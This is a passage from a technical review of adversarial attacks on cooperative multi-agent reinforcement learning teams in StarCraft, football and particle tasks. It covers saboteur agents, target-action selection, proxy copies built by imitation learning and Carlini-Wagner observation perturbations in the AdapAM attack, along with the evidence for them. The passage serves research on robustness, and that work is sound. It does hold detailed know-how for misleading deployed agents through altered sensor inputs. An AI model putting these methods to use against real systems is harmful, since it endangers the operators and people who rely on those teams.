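where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The teammates' policies are fixed, so they count as part of the environment and the attacker has an ordinary single-agent problem to solve. The sum over time is essential. A Stalker that backs away from the fight costs its team little at that moment, and the loss comes several steps later, when the others are outnumbered.

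The Stalker that Guo and colleagues controlled learned something like this. It hid behind its teammates while they fought, then walked forward and died once they were dead. Another of their tests suggests that a saboteur does more harm than an absent unit, so having only four units fighting five may not fully explain the team's defeat. Teams of 10 marines trained to fight 11 won almost every time, yet a QMIX team of 11 with one saboteur won only 6.25% of its battles against 11. The comparison is imperfect because the team of 11 had never learned to fight with 10.

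Why train a policy at all, when QMIX already estimates the value of every joint action? The trouble is that these estimates can be badly wrong for a team with a misbehaving member. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, give a small example. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team receives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If QMIX weights all four joint actions equally, this is one of its two best possible fits (the other is its mirror image):

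| Joint action | True value | QMIX's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 1/3 |
| B, A | 0 | 1/3 |
| B, B | 1 | 1/3 |

QMIX requires each agent to rank its own actions in the same order whatever its partner does, but here the right order depends on the partner. The estimate therefore gives the same value to one agent switching to B, which ruins the team, and to both switching, which does no harm. Anyone planning an attack with these values would underestimate the harm of misleading one agent.

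QMIX's training target adds an error of its own. As in other forms of Q-learning, it is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{u}'),$$

where **u**′ is the next joint action. The maximum assumes that every agent, the victim included, plays as well as possible from the next step on. At best, then, the estimate covers the cost of a single mistake. An attacker who means to mislead the victim for the whole battle needs to know the cost of all of them.

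Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a replacement value function on the play of an already trained QMIX team, with some random actions mixed in. The function learns from the action the team actually takes next instead of the best one available. They attacked the team using either this function or QMIX's own values to choose one victim and its target action at every step. On 3s5z, with three Stalkers and five Zealots a side, the team's win rate fell to 32% with the replacement and 48% with QMIX's own values. On 2s3z it was 52% with either. With eight marines a side, QMIX's own values worked slightly better, leaving the team a 74% win rate, compared with 84% under the replacement. Each figure comes from only 32 battles, so the 3s5z result is suggestive and the marine result could easily be chance.

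Lin and colleagues also tried two simple rules that need no adversarial policy. One picks the victim's action with the lowest joint value according to QMIX, and the other picks the action with the lowest value by the victim's own estimate. The two rules gave nearly the same results. This is expected because QMIX, as described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), combines the agents' values using non-negative weights. If the teammates' actions stay fixed, the action with the lowest value for the victim also has the lowest joint estimate, apart from ties.

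Aiming for the victim's lowest-rated action was enough to reduce the team's win rate to 0%. A learned adversarial policy could not lower it further, so this result is not evidence that an attacker has to learn one, at least on this map.

### From a target action to a false observation

The team's reward has no useful gradient with respect to the victim's observation, because the victim takes whichever action it rates highest. A small change to the observation either leaves that choice the same or switches it abruptly. The attacker therefore can't use the simpler method of computing in one step how the reward responds to the observation. Instead, it picks a target action first and then works with the victim's scores for each action, which change smoothly with the observation.

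The observations are also short. The victim's network receives 96 numbers, while one 84×84 image of the kind used in the driving experiments has 7,056 pixels. If the score were linear and the average weight were the same, an attacker would need an ε about 73 times larger on the StarCraft observation to move the score as far. Real networks will not follow that ratio exactly, but tiny changes to so few inputs cannot add up to much.

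Some target actions may therefore be out of reach, however harmful they would be. Lin and colleagues made a regularised version of the adversarial policy that prefers actions the victim can be pushed into. Its loss has the general form

$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda R .$$

L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss for harming the team, R is a penalty on target actions that are hard to induce, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the team would lose 5 points if the agent retreated, but the attacker can induce a retreat only 20% of the time. The team would lose 2 points if the agent attacked the wrong enemy, which the attacker can induce 90% of the time. The expected losses are 1 point and 1.8 points, so attacking the wrong enemy is the better target action. With λ at zero, the policy would target retreat and usually fail to induce it.

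To alter the observation, they adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which co-author Nicolas Papernot had earlier helped develop for classifiers. Their variant, d-JSMA, calculates how the victim's score for each action responds to each feature, then looks for the pair of features that, if changed together, would most raise the target action's score relative to the others. It changes those two, recalculates, and repeats until the victim chooses the target action or it reaches the limit on changes. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, it changes a few features by a large amount, which suits an observation with few features.

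### How much damage, and with how large a change

The full attack cut the average team reward from 20 to 9.4 and the win rate from 98.9% to 0%. (The 98.9% for the undisturbed team comes from the abstract; a table in the paper has 99.80%.) The reward fell by only about half because SMAC gives rewards for damage and kills as well as for victory, and the team still damaged its opponents before it lost.

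The perturbations had an average L1 norm of 8.3. This norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features, so 8.3 could come from changing each of the 96 features by about 0.09, or from changing eight or nine of them by a full unit. Since d-JSMA selects features in pairs, it probably made large changes to a few features. For a health feature scaled from 0 to 1, a full unit is the difference between an enemy at full health and a dead one. Although the attack targets only one agent, its changes to that agent's observation are not small.

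Other tests on 2s3z give some idea of how much the method matters:

| Test on a QMIX team | Interference | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | None | 98.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | Untargeted gradient attack on one victim | 28.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | Random actions forced on one victim | 3.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Learned target actions, induced with d-JSMA | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Untargeted attack on the agents' observations, up to 0.05 per feature | 9.38% |
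| Guo and colleagues | Direct control of one Stalker | 0% |
| Zhou and Liu | Untargeted attack on one agent at a time, up to 0.1 per feature | 65% |
| Zhou and Liu | Targeted attack on one agent at a time, up to 0.1 per feature | 52% |

Under Zhou and Liu's targeted attack, the team still won about half its battles, so the 0% win rate under Lin and colleagues' attack looks less inevitable. A limit of 0.1 on each of 96 features would allow a total change of 9.6, more than the 8.3 that Lin and colleagues needed. Zhou and Liu's attack was probably weaker because a limit on every feature rules out large changes to the few that matter most. But Zhou and Liu also took only a single gradient step and could switch victims at every step of the battle, so the two attacks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

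### What the attacker still needs

Lin and colleagues fixed the victim in advance, although the most important member of a team may change as a battle develops. Later attacks choose a victim at each step, but He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, again used a fixed victim, one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z. Their attack trains a network on recorded perturbations, giving more weight to those that did the most harm, and uses earlier perturbations to generate each new one. It reduced the team's reward and win rate more than several attacks designed for single agents. Success on one easy map is also limited evidence about others. When Chen and colleagues used Lin's attack as a baseline on four other SMAC maps, ordinary teams still won 25% to 47% of their battles.

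Learning the target actions also takes a good deal of access, because the attacker has to control the victim through many battles. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) objected in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* that this is resource-intensive and may not be possible in practice. They proposed instead to learn a model of the environment and search for perturbations that push the model's predicted next state toward a known failure, such as a walking robot falling over. A rough model was enough, since one trained for a single pass on 200,000 samples worked about as well as one trained for up to 100 passes on a million.

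Pham and colleagues tested this on simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents, and compared their attack with an adapted version of Lin's. On a four-legged robot, with changes of up to 0.05, their attack reduced the team's reward by 66% more on average than the adapted version did. In a particle environment, the adapted version's adversarial policy never learned to lower the reward effectively. This is some evidence that learning the target actions can fail, though Pham and colleagues, who were proposing a competing attack, had adapted Lin's to continuous actions, a setting it was not designed for.

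Both approaches need the victim's parameters. Pham and colleagues compute gradients through the victim's policy, and d-JSMA needs to know how the victim's scores respond to each feature. An adversarial policy can be learned from rewards alone, so only the step that alters the observation makes Lin's attack white-box. Lin and colleagues suggested that an attacker could use a replica of the victim's network instead, but they did not test one.

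d-JSMA might be particularly poorly suited to attacks through a replica because it changes only the few features that look most influential. If the replica ranks those features wrongly, the attacker could change inputs that have little effect on the real agent. An attack that changes every feature would be more likely to include the influential ones, but spreading the changes over a 96-number observation would make each one weaker.

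## How AdapAM chooses a victim and misleads it

Lin and colleagues fixed the victim before the battle and needed its parameters to alter its observation. AdapAM, which Chen and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, drops both restrictions. The attacker learns to choose a victim at every step and computes the false observation on a proxy. An attacked step goes like this:

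1. The attacker reads the global state s and chooses a victim i.
2. The attacker chooses a target action ã for that victim.
3. Using the proxy of agent i, the attacker looks for a small change to the observation o_i that makes the proxy prefer ã.
4. The real agent i receives the altered observation, its teammates receive their true ones, and all of them act.

The attacker has to train the proxies first, because learning which victim to choose already involves steps 3 and 4.

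### A victim first, then an action

On the SMAC map 27m_vs_30m, the attacker can choose among 27 marines, and each marine has 36 actions: shoot one of 30 enemies, move in one of four directions, stop, or do nothing. That makes 972 pairs of victim and target action. Chen and colleagues split the choice between two classifiers:

$$\pi_\phi(i,\tilde a \mid s) = C_{\phi_1}(i \mid s)\; C_{\phi_2}(\tilde a \mid s, i).$$

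The first classifier turns the global state into a probability for each marine, and the attacker draws a victim from these probabilities. The second takes the state and a list of 27 numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks the victim, and gives a probability for each action. Together the classifiers have 27 + 36 = 63 outputs, instead of one for each of the 972 victim-action pairs. The product of their probabilities can still represent any distribution over these pairs.

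The split probably helps mainly because all the marines share the second classifier. If pulling one front-line marine out of the fight hurts the team, the attacker doesn't have to learn this separately for the other 26. But the attacker still has 972 pairs to evaluate in each state, and the two choices depend on each other. Suppose the worst action the attacker can induce in marine A makes the team lose 1 point, and the worst in marine B makes it lose 3. B is the better victim, but the first classifier can learn this only after the second has learned what to do with B. Chen and colleagues argue that learning both choices at once would make convergence difficult. They don't report testing a single combined classifier, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

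Many pairs are also useless, such as any that combines a dead marine with a shot. Chen and colleagues describe no rule that excludes them, so the attacker presumably has to learn to avoid them.

Other researchers choose victims differently. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the problem as rarely studied and compares its own method with several others. One of these links every pair of agents that can observe each other and picks the agents with the most links. Zhou and Liu used differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate choices and keeps the better ones. AdapAM replaces such a search with a network that gives an answer immediately, but only after a long training phase.

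The MinMax Attack in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* picks its victims at random so that a convenient choice cannot inflate the result. Even on the same team, random choice measures the harm from misleading a typical agent, while an attack that learns which victims to choose tries to find the worst case.

The MinMax Attack also misleads several agents at once and chooses their target actions together, because the joint harm can exceed the sum of the separate harms. For example, if two defenders can each cover the goal alone, misleading just one does no harm, but misleading both makes their team concede a goal. An AdapAM attacker can mislead only one victim per step, so it can exploit this only if the first defender is still out of position when it misleads the second.

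### Learning from the team's losses

The attacker trains the two classifiers by reinforcement learning, with the team's reward turned upside down:

$$r^{\alpha}_t = -R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}).$$

In SMAC, the attacker's reward is highest when the team's units do almost no damage to the enemy. The reward measures only effectiveness, with no penalty for a large perturbation or for getting caught, although Chen and colleagues say that the selection policy balances effectiveness against stealth. Any stealth the selection policy provides comes from the limit of one victim per step.

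In the training algorithm, the attacker draws a victim and a target action, computes the false observation and lets the real team act on it. The attacker then stores the state, the victim, the target action (whether or not the victim took it), the attacker's reward and the next state. Over many attempts, it learns the value of trying to induce an action, including the attempts that fail. This steers the attacker away from actions that are hard to induce, whereas Lin and colleagues needed a separate penalty to do so.

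The learning method is soft actor-critic (SAC), in a version for discrete choices. The *actor* is the selection policy. The *critic* is a network Q that estimates how much the attacker will gain in the long run from choosing a given pair in a given state. The critic learns to match the target

$$y = r^{\alpha}_t + \gamma\left[\bar Q(s_{t+1}, i', \tilde a') - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(i', \tilde a' \mid s_{t+1})\right],$$

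where the attacker's own policy supplies the next pair (i′, ã′). Unlike QMIX's own values, the critic therefore estimates the harm of an attack that continues.

The logarithmic term makes the method "soft". Since −log π is larger for less probable choices, it rewards keeping several options open. The actor adjusts its parameters to minimise the average of α log π − Q, which favours valuable pairs without settling on one too early. For fixed values of Q, the best policy gives each pair a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If three pairs have Q values of 3.0, 2.9 and 0 and α is 0.5, the attacker chooses them with probabilities of about 0.55, 0.45 and 0.001. With α at 0.05, the first pair's probability rises to 0.88. The larger α is useful early in training, when a difference of 0.1 between two estimates may well be an error.

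The other details keep the learning stable. AdapAM uses two critics because a single one tends to drift towards overestimates. Each critic has a slow copy, written Q̄ above, that supplies the target and moves only 0.5% of the way towards its critic at each update. The copy needs about 138 updates to close half of a gap, so the target changes slowly while the critic is trained to match it.

SAC can learn from the same stored step many times, so it needs less data, but the attacker still has to disturb the team for many episodes. Chen and colleagues don't report how many. For comparison, Andam and colleagues say in an earlier version of *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that previous methods need millions of samples and their own attack needs 1,000.

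### Copies trained against a discriminator

To train the proxies, Chen and colleagues use a method from Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, or MAGAIL for short. Each agent i gets two networks. The *generator* is the proxy, which turns observations into actions. The *discriminator* D_i receives an observation and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the proxy and not from the real agent. Training pits the two against each other:

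$$\min_{\psi}\,\max_{\omega}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_\psi}\Big[\sum_i \log D_{\omega_i}(o_i,a_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i \log\big(1-D_{\omega_i}(o_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first average is over pairs from the proxies, and the second is over recorded pairs from the real team. Training adjusts the discriminators' parameters ω to raise the total, so that they give high values to the proxies' pairs and low values to the real ones. It also adjusts the proxies' parameters ψ to lower the total. If the proxies become perfect imitations, no discriminator can do better than output 0.5 for every pair.

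In each round of Song and colleagues' algorithm, the current proxies act in the environment to produce a batch of observation-action pairs. The algorithm draws a batch of the same size from the recordings, updates the discriminators on both, and then improves the proxies by reinforcement learning. A proxy's reward for a pair is in effect −log D, and the proxies never receive the team's own reward. A pair that the discriminator correctly classifies as a proxy's, with D = 0.9, gives a reward of about 0.1, while a more convincing pair, with D = 0.2, gives 1.6.

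Behavioural cloning compares actions only on recorded observations, so it never tests for the drift that sets in when a copy acts on its own. In MAGAIL the copies act during training, and the discriminators learn to recognise the unusual situations they drift into. This requires an environment in which the copies can run, so recordings alone are not enough. *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (2020) explains that the single-agent original, GAIL, treats the environment as a black box and learns by sampling from it. The attacker therefore doesn't need the environment's equations.

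Song and colleagues compared the methods on cooperative navigation, a particle task in which three agents must cover three landmarks. Each recorded episode had 50 steps. The real agents averaged a reward of −13.50, and agents acting at random averaged −128.13.

| Recorded episodes | Behavioural cloning | MAGAIL, one discriminator per agent | MAGAIL, assuming a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −56.82 | −50.00 | −46.66 |
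| 200 | −43.10 | −25.61 | −23.10 |
| 300 | −35.66 | −24.10 | −21.53 |
| 400 | −25.83 | −15.55 | −15.30 |

Copies trained with MAGAIL on 200 episodes did about as well as clones trained on 400. AdapAM targets fully cooperative teams but uses the version of MAGAIL with one discriminator per agent. The version that assumes a shared reward did slightly better for such teams. The experts in this task followed a formula that Song and colleagues wrote, so the result is weak evidence about copying a trained StarCraft team.

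That result also concerns reward, whereas an attacker needs copies that make the same choices as the originals. Two teams can cover the landmarks equally well while their individual agents act differently. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), a different group from AdapAM's, distinguish "accuracy", which means earning a similar reward, from "fidelity", which means behaving like the original even where the original is wrong. They copied single agents with GAIL, reported 97% fidelity, and found that adversarial examples transferred more often when they used the copies. Before copying an agent, they trained a classifier to recognise from its behaviour which family of learning algorithms had produced it, because a copy built on a different algorithm can behave quite differently. AdapAM has no such step, although its experiments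 attack teams trained with QMIX, which learns values, and MAGAIL trains its copies with an actor-critic method.

MAGAIL's main advantage over cloning, resistance to drift, may not matter much to an attacker whose proxies never control the team during the attack. The attacker needs proxies that are accurate on altered observations, and the recordings contain no such observations. When a proxy reaches an unfamiliar situation during training, its discriminator can detect that the real agent doesn't go there, but the recordings don't show what the real agent would do there. Proxy G in the earlier two-number example, which matched every recorded action but had misleading gradients, would easily score well in this training.

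The proxies' lack of memory may also be a problem. Chen and colleagues define both the real policies and the proxies as functions of the current observation alone, but the standard QMIX agent has a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. If the attacked teams used that design, the proxies as defined could not fully reproduce them.

### Finding the false observation

With a proxy in hand, the attacker looks for an altered observation õ that minimises

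$$\|o-\tilde o\|_2 + f(\tilde o), \qquad f(\tilde o)=\max\Big(\max_{a\neq\tilde a} Z(a\mid\tilde o)-Z(\tilde a\mid\tilde o),\;0\Big).$$

Z(a | õ) is the proxy's score for action a before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second is a penalty equal to the highest score among the other actions minus the target action's score, or zero if the target action scores at least as high. Chen and colleagues took this approach from Carlini and Wagner, who developed it to attack image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

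Suppose the proxy scores attacking at 2.0, retreating at 1.2 and staying put at 0.5, and the attacker wants the victim to retreat. The highest-scoring alternative to retreating is attacking, so the penalty is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. Staying put doesn't affect the penalty unless it becomes the highest-scoring alternative. Suppose also that each unit of distance the observation moves in the best direction raises the score for retreating by 2.5 and lowers the score for attacking by 1.5. The gap then closes by 4 per unit and disappears at a distance of 0.2, where both scores are 1.7. The penalty plus the distance, which the search minimises, has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. Moving further would add distance without reducing the penalty, so the search stops at the tie.

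A tie on the proxy is a poor place to stop. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that a slight further change may undo the effect even on the network the attacker used for the calculation. With a proxy, the problem is worse because the real agent's scores will differ a little anyway. If the real agent favours attacking by just 0.15 more than the proxy does, it goes on attacking:

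| Distance moved | Proxy: attack | Proxy: retreat | Penalty | Real agent's lead for attacking | Real agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | attack |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | attack |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0 | 0.15 | attack |
| 0.325 | 1.51 | 2.01 | 0 | −0.35 | retreat |

The last row is what Carlini and Wagner's full method would produce with a *confidence margin* of 0.5. Their penalty has −κ where AdapAM's has 0:

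$$f(\tilde o)=\max\Big(\max_{a\neq\tilde a} Z(a\mid\tilde o)-Z(\tilde a\mid\tilde o),\;-\kappa\Big).$$

With κ = 0.5, the penalty keeps falling until the target action leads by 0.5. This requires a perturbation more than 60% larger, but the attack can then tolerate some error in the proxy.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero in their main experiments, where they computed perturbations on the same network they attacked. They raised it to make perturbations transfer to other networks. To test this, they trained two digit classifiers, each on half of the data, and used perturbations computed on one to attack the other. The share that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Against a network trained with defensive distillation, a technique meant to resist such attacks, they needed a κ of 40. AdapAM's formula keeps κ at zero, the setting meant for a network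 the attacker can inspect, although its attack depends entirely on transfer.

No single value of κ would suit every proxy, because doubling all of a proxy's scores doubles every lead without changing its preferred action. The recordings show which actions the real agent took but not how close its decisions were, so the size of the proxy's leads depends partly on how the attacker trained the proxy. An attacker would have to choose κ by trying perturbations on the real agent.

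The formula also lacks the constant c that Carlini and Wagner put in front of the penalty. They minimise the distance plus c times the penalty, using the smallest c that works. Without c, the formula can be smallest when the attacker changes nothing. This would happen if the gap in the example closed by only 0.5 per unit of distance, because reaching the tie would add 1.6 in distance and remove only 0.8 in penalty. With c = 3, it would remove 2.4, so moving towards the tie would reduce the total. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though the larger values led to larger changes than necessary. A fixed weight of 1 may therefore have worked well enough for AdapAM, but this again depends on the scale of the proxy's scores.

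The formula also leaves out the budget ε, although Chen and colleagues first define the task as finding a perturbation no larger than ε. Minimising the distance favours small changes but doesn't rule out large ones. If only a huge change can make the proxy retreat, and the gap closes fast enough along the way, the minimum lies at that huge change. The MinMax Attack brings each perturbation back within ε after every update. An AdapAM attacker could do the same, or could leave the observation unchanged whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget. Chen and colleagues specify neither rule, though the two would give different results.

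With a fixed budget, an attacker who expects the proxy to be slightly wrong could also use the whole budget to create a larger lead, which is arguably the better choice. If ε = 0.3 in the example, moving the full 0.3 would give retreating a lead of 0.4 on the proxy and 0.25 on the real agent.

Chen and colleagues write that Carlini and Wagner's technique can misguide the target agent "with a 100% success rate". Carlini and Wagner got that figure by attacking networks whose parameters they knew completely, and they counted an attack as a success however large a change it took. AdapAM's attacker has complete knowledge only of the proxy's parameters, and a limit of ε would rule out larger changes. The result therefore shows at most that the attacker can probably always find *some* observation that makes the proxy choose the target action.

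### How strict the black box is

Chen and colleagues call their setting "strict black-box" and say that the attacker can access only the team's observations and actions. The attacker indeed never reads a parameter of the real policies and doesn't need to know how they were trained. But the method as they describe it takes a good deal more than recordings:

| Part of the attack | What the attacker needs |
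|---|---|
| Training the proxies | Recordings of every agent's observations and actions, and an environment in which the copies can act |
| Training the selection policy | The real team, playing under attack for many episodes, and its reward |
| Choosing a victim during the attack | The global state at every attacked step |
| Misleading the victim | The ability to alter the observation of any agent at any time |

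The global state includes more than any one agent observes. This makes little difference in the football tasks, because every agent sees everything. In SMAC, the attacker would have to reconstruct the state from the observations of all surviving units, and would still miss enemies that none of them can see. Chen and colleagues don't test a selection policy that uses such a reconstruction.

Although AdapAM alters only one observation per step, the attacker also needs access to every agent's input, because the victim can change from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could deliver the perturbation as a patch on an agent's camera. But a printed patch stays on one camera and shows a fixed pattern, so it could not deliver a perturbation that the attacker recomputes at every step for a victim that can change. The attack is much better suited to an intruder in the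 network that carries the sensor data.

The paper gives two accounts of what the attacker controls during training. In its threat model, the attacker controls the environment and can fully control the victim's actions, as a driver can take the wheel from an autonomous car. Yet when discussing rival attacks, Chen and colleagues call permission to manipulate an agent's actions "a rare case in practice". The training algorithm doesn't require control over actions, because the attacker alters observations and the real agents choose their own actions. If the attacker learned from these perturbations, failed attempts lowered the value of actions that are hard to induce. If the attacker forced the actions, every attempt succeeded in training, and the selection policy could have learned to aim for actions that no small perturbation will produce.

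Training on the real team is also hard to hide, because its operators would surely investigate if it kept losing for thousands of episodes. An attacker who already has proxies could avoid this by training the selection policy in a simulator, on a team made up entirely of proxies, so that the real team would face only the finished attack. MAGAIL's resistance to drift would matter here because the proxies would have to play whole games. Chen and colleagues don't try this, and the selection policy would probably lose some accuracy, since it would learn the proxies' weaknesses along with the real team's.

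### The missing transfer rate

The attack depends on transfer, but Chen and colleagues don't measure it. They don't report how often the proxies choose the same action as the real agents on ordinary observations, or how often a victim takes the target action after a perturbation. They also don't replace one component at a time, for example by using cloned proxies or choosing victims at random.

Damage to the team, however large, cannot replace these measurements, because the selection policy learns from results. Suppose that whenever the attacker aims for "retreat", the perturbation instead makes the real marine shoot at an enemy that is nearly out of reach. If the misplaced shots hurt the team, the critic assigns "retreat" a high value and the attacker keeps choosing it, even though the marine never retreats. The team could lose every battle this way with a transfer rate near zero.

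Such an attack would still expose a weakness in the team, so the distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the team is fragile. It does matter for Chen and colleagues' explanation, which is that the proxies approximate the real agents closely enough for an action chosen using the proxies to work on the real agents. If the perturbations work mainly as well-timed disturbances, cruder perturbations might be just as effective, and the attacker would not need to copy any agents.

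The transfer rate would have taken almost no extra work to record. The attacker already observes the team's actions, so the experimenters would only have had to count how often the victim took the target action when it would otherwise have done something else. They could find out what it would otherwise have done by giving the same policy the unaltered observation.

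## How much damage AdapAM does and how easily it is detected

Chen and colleagues measure how much AdapAM lowers a team's reward and win rate, how large its perturbations are, and how well an existing detector finds the agents it misleads. They don't measure transfer. AdapAM did more damage than the rival attacks on six of eight tasks and scored best on both measures of stealth. It is hard to tell how much the copies contributed to these results, because the rival attacks differ from AdapAM in several ways.

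### The teams and the rival attacks

The eight tasks are four SMAC battles, two football scenarios and two particle tasks. For each task, Chen and colleagues attacked an ordinary team trained with QMIX and a "robust" team trained with ROMANCE, which exposes a team to attackers during training. The results may not carry over to teams trained with MAPPO. When Guo and colleagues altered the observations of 11 marines by up to 0.05 per feature, a QMIX team went from winning every battle to winning none, while a MAPPO team still won 31.25% of its battles.

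The four rival attacks need very different kinds of access:

| Attack | Agents affected at each step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | One, which can change | Proxies, the global state, and training against the team |
| MASafe | All | Access to every agent's input |
| AMCA | Those that a search rates as important | The team's joint value function |
| AMI | One, fixed in advance | Control of that agent's actions |
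| Lin | One, fixed in advance | The victim's parameters |

Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced AMCA in *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* (2024). It finds "critical agents", which can change over time, and perturbs their observations to induce target actions. As the title indicates, they designed it for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as forces. A StarCraft unit picks its actions from a list, so Chen and colleagues must have adapted the attack.

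Chen and colleagues use the name MASafe for Guo and colleagues' observation test, but their description differs from the original. Guo and colleagues computed each perturbation from the gradient of the agent's own network, which requires access to the network's parameters. Chen and colleagues describe MASafe as "random perturbations" to all agents' observations. If that is accurate, their MASafe is a noise attack that requires no knowledge of the policies.

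### How often the teams still win

With the attacker acting at every step, a perturbation rate of 100%, the teams won this share of their battles:

| Battle and team | No attack | AdapAM | MASafe | AMCA | AMI | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 6% | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| 8m, robust | 94% | 0% | 10% | 14% | 22% | 37% |
| bane_vs_bane, ordinary | 100% | 22% | 16% | 30% | 36% | 43% |
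| bane_vs_bane, robust | 90% | 24% | 21% | 31% | 33% | 38% |
| 27m_vs_30m, ordinary | 94% | 28% | 23% | 31% | 39% | 47% |
| 27m_vs_30m, robust | 84% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 37% | 45% |

On 8m, where each side has eight marines, AdapAM also cut the ordinary team's average reward from 20 to 9.57. It reduced the win rate to zero on 1c3s5z and in both football scenarios as well.

In the two largest battles, MASafe did more damage than AdapAM. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for the ordinary teams but write that AdapAM has the stronger effect on robust teams "in all cases", which their figures contradict. AdapAM still comes within five percentage points of an attack that alters the observations of all 27 marines, even though it misleads only one at a time. The ranking is much the same at lower perturbation rates, with AdapAM almost always ahead except in these two battles.

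Robust training offered almost no protection against AdapAM. On 27m_vs_30m, the robust team won 29% of its battles under attack, and the ordinary team won 28%. In both football scenarios, the robust team earned a lower reward than the ordinary one, for instance 0.87 compared with 0.99 when three attackers faced one defender.

Chen and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of battles behind each figure, so it is unclear which differences are real. If each attack was tested in 100 battles, a gap like 28% against 23% is smaller than one standard error, and would need nearly 600 battles per attack to be significant at the usual 5% level. MASafe's lead in the large battles is more believable than any single comparison because it appears on both maps and against both types of team. But running more battles would not measure how much the results vary when the attacker retrains the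 selection policy from scratch, and that variation could matter more.

Some of AdapAM's leads over other attacks are too small to interpret without this information. In the particle task where agents spread out over landmarks, the ordinary team's reward was −547 without an attack, −1,059 under AdapAM and −1,057 under MASafe. Even Lin's attack, the weakest of the five, reduced the reward to −968, doing 82% as much damage as AdapAM.

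### What the comparisons say about the copies

AdapAM did more damage than two attacks whose access should have given them an advantage. Lin's attacker has exact gradients and AMI's attacker directly controls its agent's actions, so neither needs its attack to transfer from an imitated copy to the real agent. If AMI had found the most harmful actions available to its fixed agent, AdapAM's extra damage would have to come from changing which agent it attacks.

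AMI may not have found them. It left the ordinary team on 8m with 25% of its wins, whereas Guo and colleagues' saboteur left a QMIX team of 11 marines with only 6.25%. One marine in eight should be able to do at least as much harm as one in eleven. The teams and maps differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Chen and colleagues' version of AMI may have been undertrained.

AdapAM's ability to switch victims is still the most likely explanation for much of its lead, though Chen and colleagues did not test a version with a fixed or random victim, which could have confirmed this. They write that the experiments demonstrate the effects of choosing the victim and the target action, but every rival attack also differs from AdapAM in how it alters observations or actions, so the comparisons don't isolate those effects.

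The evidence that the proxies contribute to the damage is weaker, because Chen and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size on the same agents at the same moments. The only attack in the comparison that might use random noise is MASafe, which affects every agent and makes changes two to three times as large as AdapAM's. It cut the ordinary team's win rate on 8m from 100% to 6%, so these teams are very sensitive to bad inputs. Noise of AdapAM's size, added to the agents that AdapAM selects, might have caused little of the damage or most of it.

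An even simpler control would make one randomly chosen marine stand idle at every step. In 27m_vs_30m, the team would then fight with 26 active marines against 30, and its losses would show how much of AdapAM's damage comes just from wasting one action per step.

Two of the four maps, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, are among those where Ellis and colleagues found that policies can do well without observations. The other two, 8m and 27m_vs_30m, are therefore better evidence about teams that need observations.

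### The size of the perturbations

Chen and colleagues measure the size of a perturbation by its L-infinity norm, the largest change to any one feature. Their formula omits the absolute value signs, so as printed it measures only increases. The mistake is presumably in the paper and not in their code.

| Attack | Range over the eight tasks | 8m | 27m_vs_30m |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | 0.10–0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
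| Lin | 0.15–0.23 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| AMCA | 0.20–0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| MASafe | 0.31–0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

AMI has no entry because it changes actions. AdapAM's perturbations are the smallest on every task.

The experimenter sets the size of a noise attack. Guo and colleagues limited their changes to 0.05, half of AdapAM's smallest figure, and still reduced a QMIX team's wins to zero on one map. The MASafe figures of 0.31 to 0.40 therefore reflect the setting Chen and colleagues used and don't show that an attack on all agents needs changes that large.

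The AdapAM paper's version of Lin's attack also seems to be milder than the original. The original changed only a few features, by a combined average of 8.3. If no feature could change by more than 0.23, an attacker would have to alter at least 37 features to reach that total. A milder version would explain why Lin's attack did so much less damage here than on 2s3z.

AdapAM's perturbations are small partly because its search stops when it reaches a tie on the proxy, whether or not the change works on the real agent. Their size doesn't show how large a change the attacker needs unless we also know what share of them succeeded.

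### A detector that predicts what teammates will do

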